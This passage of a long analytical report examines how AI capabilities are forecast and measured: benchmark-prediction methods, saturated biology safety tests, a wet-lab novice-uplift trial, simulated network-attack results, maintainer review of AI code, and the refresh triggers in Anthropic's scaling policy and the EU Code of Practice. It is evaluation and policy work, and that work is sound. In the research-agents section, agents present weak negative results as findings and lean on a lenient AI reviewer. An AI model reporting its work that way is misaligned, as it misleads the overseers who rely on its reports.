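where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer fits all these numbers together so that the curves match the known scores as closely as possible. In the small example, a is 1 for both tests, X has difficulty 0, Y has difficulty 1, and the new model's ability is 2.94.

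The index can put an easy test and a hard one on the same scale because some models have taken both. It can therefore keep rising after the easy test is saturated, which a plain average of percentages could not do. A model's ability estimate also gives a predicted score on every benchmark in the index, including those the model has not taken.

A single number cannot show that a model is better at a particular skill, such as coding, than would be expected from its general level. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that the scores behind the index reflect general capability plus a remainder that differs between developers.

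A forecaster can convert an ECI score into a time horizon by fitting a line between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon for models that have both, then reading off the value for a new model. Epoch AI's predictions for three models from late 2025 were off by up to about a factor of 2 and put the models in the wrong order. A factor of 2 is three to four months of progress at recent rates, which may be acceptable when describing the whole field. The prediction was too high for Google's model and too low for those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences between developers could explain this, though three models are too few to tell.

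Analysts can also use an index of this kind to judge whether progress is accelerating. They fit one line to the scores of earlier models and another to those of later models, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the ratio was 1.9. The method avoids the false slowdown that appears when a percentage score approaches 100, but it assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Few tests are hard enough to separate the newest models, so this assumption has the least support at the top of the scale, where a recent acceleration would appear.

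### Newer methods

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to improve on low-rank prediction. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use the text of models' stored answers as well as their scores. Their method turns each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds models that answered similar questions in similar ways and predicts a missing score from the five most similar models. The models need not have answered the same questions.

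Combining this with a low-rank method like BenchPress's reduced the average error by up to 28%, depending on the data. On 16 tasks in mathematics, science and judging other models' answers, the error fell from 9.6 to 6.9 points. On 18 tasks in mathematics, translation, medicine and law, it fell only from 10.5 to 10.0 points when results from all 93 models were available, a difference that could be due to chance.

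Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on more than a million artificial tables with missing entries. The network can fill in real tables, such as film ratings or benchmark scores, without further training. In a test that allowed 15 known benchmarks, it did better than a standard statistical method on two collections of benchmark scores, one of them an early version of the BenchPress table, and worse on two others. No method is best on every table, so anyone choosing one should first hide some known scores in their own table and check how well the method predicts them.

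### When the predictions fail

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons for large errors and found that eight clearly mattered. Benchmarks were harder to predict if:

- models' scores on them varied widely
- few models had taken them
- no other benchmark followed them closely.

Models were harder to predict if:

- they were not reasoning models
- they had low scores
- no other model had a similar pattern of results
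- few of their scores were known
- the table contained only much older models.

The typical error for the model whose scores were hardest to predict was about 40 times that for the easiest. Removing benchmarks on the same subject made no clear difference, so the method depends on which scores rise and fall together, regardless of subject.

Some of those links are accidental. Scores on a test of professional tasks and a test of wide-ranging web search had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models, all frontier models, had scores on both. In such a small group, the strongest model tends to come first on every test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the correlation does not mean that one skill predicts the other.

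### Unusual models and missing skills

Scores are hardest to predict for a model with an unusual pattern of abilities, which may also be the model that most needs a safety test. Suppose the developer in the small example had trained the new model heavily on tasks like those in test Y, adding 2 to its log-odds there. It would score 98% on Y instead of the predicted 87%, and no one could tell this from its score on X. Fine-tuning a model for programming could have this effect, as it also made GPT-5.2-Codex better at hacking.

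Helm and colleagues ran a harder test than the one that produced the 4.6-point figure. Before each prediction, they removed all other models from the same developer, and low-rank prediction then had an average error of about 10 to 21 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 4.6-point figure is a median, which gives less weight to large misses than an average does, and because Helm and colleagues used other tables, some with results from only ten models. Removing a developer's other models may not be the main cause of the larger error, since it had no clear effect when Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried it. But the gap is still too large to assume an error of 4.6 points in a new setting.

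BenchPress also cannot predict a score on a test that no other model has taken. A developer with a private test of weapons knowledge could add its earlier models' results on that test to the table. But there would be few such results, and they would help little if all of them were close to zero. In an experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all but a few models' results on the benchmark whose scores they wanted to predict. With five results left, the range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time was 32 points wide. With 20, it was still 23 points wide.

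A suite of safety tests was the benchmark least correlated with any other. Its highest correlation was 0.62, with a programming test. General ability may be a poor guide to whether a model behaves safely, though one benchmark is only weak evidence of this.

### Scores that developers report

Zeng and Papailiopoulos took about four in five of their scores from developers' own materials, but also say that about half came from outside the company that made the model. Both can be true if many scores come from tables in which developers compare their models with rivals' models. When sources disagreed, the two researchers preferred the figure in the developer's announcement to one from an independent leaderboard.

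The scores BenchPress uses come from tests with different prompts, tools and computing budgets, and changing the testing software alone can move a result by more than 5 points. BenchPress therefore predicts roughly what a developer would have published, which may differ from what a careful independent test would find. Inflated scores are the less dangerous error when the aim is to show that a model lacks a capability, because they make the model look too capable. Refusals and weak elicitation make a model look less capable than it is, and BenchPress would carry that error into its predictions.

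Published scores also can't be used to check predictions for the empty cells, which make up more than three-quarters of the table. Measuring the error there requires running the tests. The empty cells are not a random selection because, as Helm and colleagues point out, whether a model has a result on a benchmark depends on the developer, the release date and how well the model was likely to do. Their experiments hid scores at random, so they don't test how accurate predictions are when scores are missing for these reasons.

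### Thresholds and rare large misses

BenchPress can also give a range for each prediction. A small additional model estimates how risky a prediction is, from how much other methods disagree with it and how much data supports it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided past errors by these risk estimates and found the value q that 90% of the results fell below. For a new prediction p with risk r, the 90% prediction interval is

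p − qr to p + qr.

The risk estimates are useful. Among the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, the median error was only 1.8 points. But the 90% intervals extended about 13.5 points on either side.

A margin of 13.5 points either way is too wide for many safety thresholds. On OpenAI's laboratory-procedures test, a predicted score of 30% would mean anything from 16.5% to 43.5%. The indicative threshold is 36.4%, so the prediction would have to be below 22.9% for the whole interval to fall under it. On OpenAI's know-how test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than 2 points above the expert baseline. OpenAI could not have determined which side of the baseline the model was on using a method with a typical error of 4 or 5 points.

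The median error can be small no matter how large the worst errors are. If 51 out of 100 predictions are off by 4 points and the other 49 by 40, the median error is 4 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median because a few large misses would have dominated an average. That is reasonable for describing typical accuracy, but a developer deciding whether to release a model without safeguards needs to know about the large misses.

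The 90% interval helps only partly, because it does not show how far outside it the other 10% of scores fall. An evaluator who predicted 20 scores this way should expect about two to fall outside their intervals. The 90% rate also holds only on average and only for cases like those in the table, so it does not apply to a frontier model with a new ability.

### Adding a few real answers

An evaluator who is unsure about a predicted score can run part of the test. Helm and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a test score, predicting it without any answers from the test and scoring answers to only eight of its questions. The table gives the average errors.

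| Method | 18 tasks (mathematics, translation, medicine, law) | 16 tasks (mathematics, science, judging answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction without answers from the test | 10.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Score on eight questions alone | 9.2 points | 8.1 points |
| Eight questions combined with prediction | 7.3 points | 5.0 points |

Eight questions were thus about as informative as everything known from other tests, and using both was better than using either.

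*CollabEval* (2026) describes a way to get a margin of error from such a mixture. It predicts the model's result on each question from the results of related models, then uses the questions the model has really answered to correct the predictions. In its usual form, this kind of correction is

estimated score = average prediction for all questions + average of (actual − predicted) on the questions asked.

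Suppose the predictions for a 1,000-question test average 30%, but on 100 questions chosen at random the model scores 8 percentage points higher than predicted. The corrected estimate is 38%. If the threshold were 36.4%, the prediction alone would have wrongly placed the model below it. Unlike BenchPress, *CollabEval* has the model's real answers to some of the test's questions, so it can attach a confidence interval with a statistical guarantee. The method avoids the most testing when the test is long. OpenAI's laboratory test has only 52 procedures, so a developer with access to the model would do better to run all of it.

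## Test scores as a stand-in for ability in practice

Even an accurately predicted score measures only how well a model does on a test. People usually want to know something else, such as whether a novice could make a virus with the model's help, or whether a software project would accept its code. Evaluators often run a test that is easier to carry out and infer the answer from the score.

### Why failing says more than passing

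Inferring practical ability from a test score can go wrong in two ways. A model that lacks the ability can score well if the test leaves out something the work requires, such as hands-on laboratory skill. A model can also score badly despite having the ability, for example because of weak elicitation or a refusal.

An inexpensive test can still help rule out an ability if it is an easier version of the real task. A model that cannot answer written questions about virology is unlikely to guide a beginner through making a virus, so failing is good evidence that it lacks that ability. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because the real task requires more than answering questions.

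How much evaluators can learn from a test result depends on how often models without the ability would pass anyway. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass an easy test 95% of the time. If they can also estimate the pass rate for models without the ability, they can use Bayes' rule to update the 20% once they know the result.

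| Share of models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 44% |
| 70% | 4% | 25% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, a fail almost rules out the ability. In the last row, nearly every model passes, with or without the ability, so the evaluators are left with the 20% they started from. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens when a real safety test becomes saturated. A pass does not prove that a model is dangerous, but the evaluators no longer have evidence that it is safe.

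### Claude Opus 4.6 and the saturated biology tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a capability threshold, from harder rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Most of the company's tests are rule-out tests. Anthropic wrote that its automated biology benchmarks for one threshold, substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, were "largely saturated and no longer provide meaningful signal for rule-out".

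Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, which Anthropic uses as a weak proxy for designing new weapons. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on part of the same test. Opus 4.6 was also the first Claude model to pass the lower limit on all six tasks in a computational biology set. On a virology test that Anthropic uses for a less demanding threshold, it scored 48.3%, more than twice the expert average of 22.1%.

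Anthropic therefore relied mainly on experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model, and on trials with human participants. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs spent up to 20 hours designing new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. In another trial, PhD-level experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. With Opus 4.6, they averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

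Anthropic originally planned to treat fewer than 4.5 errors as an important warning sign, but lowered the limit to 1.8 after consulting experts. A lower limit makes it easier to declare a model safe, so the change would matter a great deal in a close case. It did not affect the result here, because 6.6 errors is above both limits.

Opus 4.6, the newer model, did better than Opus 4.5 on the automated engineering questions (60.3% against 52.4%), but in the trials, experts using it made more critical errors than those using Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, which may explain the difference.

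Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, though it called the case less clear than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agrees with releasing the model but thinks the formal tests no longer reveal much and the system for making such decisions has broken down. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones.

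### Biology in the laboratory

Anthropic's trials compared written plans, and a good plan does not guarantee a successful experiment. Most of the evidence that AI models are good at biology also comes from written tasks. An organiser of a laboratory trial recalls in a post for METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices working on a computer with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts.

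The laboratory trial tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone and received no instructions beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models.

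Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They expected AI to make a large difference. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast completion rates were 27% with AI and 12% without.

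The result does not show that AI made no difference, because with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The participants with AI did somewhat better on most other measures. 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined all the tasks, and used it to estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

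The conclusions that the trial supports today depend partly on why the participants failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing the work, in which case improving the written advice would help only a little. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than reading about it.

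Another explanation is that the advice was wrong. Hong and colleagues noted that the models often gave incorrect answers when participants had to choose genetic material and reagents. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found frequent bad advice in the participants' conversations with the models. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. More than half of the participants without AI grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

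The trial's result has probably gone out of date faster if wrong advice was a large part of the problem than if the problem was a lack of practical skill. But the accuracy of a model's advice is also a written measure, so it cannot show that novices would now succeed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that uses raw experimental data instead of the tidy figures in published papers. This is closer to laboratory work than most written tests, though the agents only interpret the data.

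The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is weak evidence about 2026 models or people with more training. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and a developer could not use them to rule out dangerous help from a current model.

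### Hacking puzzles and a simulated company network

In cyber security, the easy-to-run test is usually a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. A real attack involves many such steps across several machines. AISI built a more realistic test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

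Anthropic reports a score of about 100% for Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a public set of puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on the simulated network and never finished the attack. Anyone who used the puzzle score to judge whether the model could carry out a whole attack would have overestimated it.

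Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. A pessimistic forecaster might have treated each step of the attack as an expert puzzle with a 73% chance of success. The chance of completing all 32 would then be

0.73^32 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 24,000. To succeed 3 times in 10, a model needs a success rate of about 96% per step if the steps are independent. Many steps are presumably easier than an expert puzzle, and a model that fails at one can often try again. A puzzle score can thus mislead in either direction, depending on how the forecaster converts it into a prediction about a whole attack.

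The later version of Mythos Preview that The Decoder describes finished this attack in six of ten attempts, and the earlier version finished it in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. The results on AISI's second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, are more informative. The earlier version failed it, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. The later version completed the simulation, so a claim that ruled out this ability based on the first failure would have been wrong within weeks.

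Even the more realistic test simulated networks with no defenders trying to stop the intruder, and it did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have improved the result. AISI now plans to test models on networks with active defences, because simulations without them are also becoming too easy.

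### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

Software benchmarks usually run automatic checks on the code a model writes. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else. METR (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models, released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

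Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%, which METR treated as a perfect score. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the checks. Some rejections were about style, but in others the code failed to solve the problem or broke something else. METR thinks this gap makes the slowdown in its early-2025 trial of software developers slightly less surprising.

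The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The approval rate for human changes is based on a sample of 47, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

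Automatic checks can also reject good code. OpenAI explains that the checks were often written to confirm one particular fix, so a different but valid solution can fail. METR looked for such cases and found one among 27 issues, but the sample is small and the true share could be as high as 19%. The problem matters most for strong models, because they fail few tasks and faulty checks can cause a large share of those failures.

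Each model had one attempt and received no comments from the maintainers, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting and elicitation could solve many of the remaining problems. Its result shows how much of the models' unrevised work was ready to use, which helps in deciding how closely to supervise them.

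### Research that its experts rejected

Research is even harder to score automatically, because part of the work is deciding which question to ask and when to abandon an approach. Opus 4.6 reached or passed Anthropic's thresholds on most of its automated AI research tests, but the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Two initially answered that it already could, and three that it probably could within three months, given better tools. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had been thinking of a different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection, so it reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. The company describes no similar follow-up with the 11 who had said no. If Anthropic checked only the five favorable answers, the follow-up could only reduce the number of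 favorable answers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judgement in a more independent way. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who had written the paper to review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent could not have seen the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. The study covered two papers and used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and computing power for experiments.

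The agents handled the engineering almost entirely on their own. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so experts can underestimate AI systems too. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

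The agents' main problem was poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A separate AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. An evaluator relying on that tool alone would also have overrated the drafts.

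Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the agents' AI reviewer raised many of the same objections and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

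Ordinary peer review would avoid some of these biases, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only those accepted. Acceptance by human reviewers is therefore another proxy, though it usually covers more of what matters than an automatic score does.

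### Whether cheap tests overstate or understate ability

The studies of code and research support the view that cheap tests overstate practical ability, and the laboratory trial is at least consistent with it. The opposing view is that the practical tests understate what models can do because the people or programs using the models did not get the best out of them. For example, in an Anthropic test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of machine-learning code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The same model therefore appeared to do less than a day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one.

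The laboratory trial also left room for better elicitation. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for the models to examine, although appearance matters in this work. But poor elicitation does not fully explain every disappointing result. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, though the estimate is imprecise. The research agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so a larger budget alone would not have helped. Showing that a better setup would close the gap requires building one and running the test again.

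Both views can be correct because they often concern different things. A company deciding whether to adopt a coding agent wants to know what its own staff will get from it with ordinary effort, which a benchmark score will often overstate. A developer making a rule-out claim has to consider what the most skilled and persistent misuser could achieve, which a practical trial with untrained users can understate, even if the trial is more realistic than a written test.

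An easy test that overstates ability is safe for ruling out danger as long as models fail it. A model that passes may still be safe because the real task is harder, but the passed test provides no evidence of that. A developer who wants to make that claim needs a harder test of the current model, with elicitation at least as good as an attacker could manage. The developer also can't mark down the score by an amount measured in another field. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes automatic checks, but that finding can't be used to decide how far to mark down a score in virology.

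## When policies and laws require a new measurement

A developer with a product ready for release has an incentive to decide that its old test results are still good enough. Some safety policies and laws therefore set refresh triggers, which are predefined conditions that require the developer to measure again or at least explain why the old results still hold.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
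|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months since the last full test | A large change soon after the test |
| Added compute | A fourfold increase since the last tested model | Better tools, prompts and token budgets for the same model |
| A jump on a general test | OpenAI's rule of investigating a 30% rise on its biochemistry test | Small gains that add up, and narrow skills |
| A change in tools or use | A new tool, further fine-tuning or wider access | Methods that outsiders discover by themselves |
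| An incident | A serious accident or a near miss | Everything before the first incident |

Calendar triggers, such as a new measurement every six months, are the easiest for outsiders to check. A compute trigger is nearly as objective, but only the developer knows how much compute it has used. Someone, usually the developer, has to judge whether a jump is large or a change is material. An incident is hard to overlook, but it may already have caused the harm that the tests were meant to prevent. Because each trigger misses something, policies usually combine several.

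### Anthropic's first rule

Anthropic has rewritten its rule more openly than most companies, so its policy is the best example of how these triggers work in practice. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

| Version | In effect from | When Anthropic had to test or report again |
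|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for some new models |

Anthropic's 2023 rule, quoted in Stein-Perlman (2024), *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic therefore could not train a model a hundred times larger and test it only at the end. The rule also required tests every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes doing both, with tests for hacking, weapons and autonomy, and repeat tests of the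 company's most capable model every three months.

The first policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should be far enough below a threshold to stay there even if effective compute grew sixfold. If a model passed, its next test would come after a fourfold increase, before the buffer ran out.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic says it did not design its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The 2024 revision of the policy dropped the sixfold figure.

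### From three months to six

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic lengthened the interval because testing every three months had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. Anthropic had also finished its latest round of testing three days late, and said the delay had let its teams improve elicitation.

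A three-day overrun matters little, but Anthropic made a more serious admission on the same page, that some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks, so omitting it could use up the entire sixfold buffer. Anthropic maintained that the risk of serious underestimation was low, and an employee later explained that the models had been so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would not have brought them up to those levels. The episode supports Anthropic's case for slower and better tests, though a company can also improve its elicitation without halving how often it tests.

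Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out how the longer interval worked. Anthropic would "routinely" carry out a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested fully. A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions:

- It did better on automated tests in risky domains by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
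- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

The first condition depended on a jump in test performance, because Anthropic inferred effective compute from test results. The outcome therefore varied with which tests Anthropic chose and how noisy they were. The second condition was based on elapsed time because Anthropic could not measure the effect of those improvements more precisely. A company official could also order a full assessment at any time.

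A full assessment required Anthropic to identify the most likely ways a model could cause harm, test for the skills involved, show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of the model, and forecast informally how far results might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

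The same policy used an easier test as an early warning for a harder one. Once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would begin testing whether it could automate AI research. This trigger doesn't depend on a date or an amount of compute, but it works only if models reach the easier level well before the dangerous one.

### The dispute over "routinely"

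Stein-Perlman thought six months between full assessments was acceptable in 2024 but objected to the word "routinely". If Anthropic carried out preliminary assessments every two months, one could fall five and a half months after the last full assessment, when the next full one was not yet due. The next preliminary assessment would come at seven and a half months, so the full assessment would start six weeks late. He wanted Anthropic to promise a full assessment at least every six months.

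An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the objection made no sense, because Stein-Perlman was asking for what, by his own description, the policy already required. Another commenter defended the new wording because it set when testing should start. The 2023 rule had implied that each round must finish within three months of the last, which the commenter considered awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. But the commenter agreed that the new rule did not quite require a full test every six months.

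The text supports Stein-Perlman, though less strongly than his example suggests. Version 2.2 doesn't specify how often "routinely" is, but it says that testing and the decision should "ideally" end within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. In his example, that target date would pass at seven months, before the full test had begun, so Anthropic would have missed its own target but not broken a firm commitment.

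Stein-Perlman said he was more worried that outsiders could not state plainly what Anthropic had promised than that it would test too rarely. He also raised the more serious problem that, as models approach a dangerous level and progress speeds up, a test from some time in the past six months becomes poor reassurance, even if the model passed it comfortably. Testing the final model before each release would be better, but it would delay releases and tempt developers to rush the tests.

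### Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, published in February 2026, replaced the testing intervals with Risk Reports. These reports cover all of the company's public models and some internal ones, and in them Anthropic explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks. A new report is due every three to six months, but is not required for every release.

The deadline now applies to a report instead of a test. Each report must include the evaluations and results for every model it covers, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results, so Anthropic could meet the deadline with a careful argument based on old tests. That may be sensible for an unchanged model, but the new rule protects less against outdated estimates than the one it replaced.

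Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite in a post published the same day. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so these tests could no longer establish whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Running the quick tests more often would not have helped.

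Anthropic also argued that one company could not keep risks low by itself, and dropped the implied commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, were alarmed by that change at first but later became more positive about the policy as a whole. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. A report without such consequences should be easier to write honestly. But Anthropic still chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

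Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when the model gains the relevant ability, so a late assessment also delays the analysis.

Anthropic changed both triggers between version 3.0 and version 3.4. In February, it compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. By July, it was comparing the model with every model whose risks it had analysed publicly, including in a system card. If each release has a system card with such an analysis, the baseline moves up with every release. Small improvements might then add up to a large one without any of them counting as significant. The regular Risk Report limits this problem because it has to cover all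 public models anyway.

The trigger for analyzing internal models also became narrower. In February it covered risks under any of the policy's capability thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons. The July version covers only automated research and AI systems that might act against their developers. An unreleased model that was much better only at biology would no longer trigger an analysis. Outsiders could still steal such a model, even though they can't otherwise use it.

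Version 3.4 also let a Risk Report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would allow more thorough reports, since staff would not have to add last-minute changes. But if reports come six months apart and each contains month-old information when published, the newest guaranteed information is seven months old just before the next report.

The hardest trigger to define has been the threshold for automated AI research. In February, Anthropic defined it as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant overall AI progress or researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified overall progress in April. In July, it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. The current threshold can be met in either of two ways.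 The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and automation plausibly did much to cause the increase. Anthropic may recognize the second condition late, because it takes several models to confirm a change in the trend.

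Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) followed an initial one in February. One of its limitations is that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and neither a fixed schedule nor a trend line would reveal such a change in advance.

### Other developers and the law

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI's system cards show that the company tests mainly around releases and publishes results with each new model. This keeps the tests close to the product people use, but unless tests are also required at set intervals, a model could stay on sale for a year without new tests while its users found better ways to exploit it.

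Laws now set deadlines too, though most of these apply to documents rather than tests. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a full list of events that should prompt a new measurement. A company that has signed the chapter must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation for each answer, a material change in use, serious incidents or near misses, and better evaluation methods. If the company deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

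The Code also says that a company must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. No update is required if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one. The first exception is the most doubtful, because a claim that a model cannot do something can become outdated while the model's weights stay the same. The duty to respond to new evidence partly covers this, but only if the company notices the evidence. Between full assessments, the Code calls for lighter tests at points that the company defines, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

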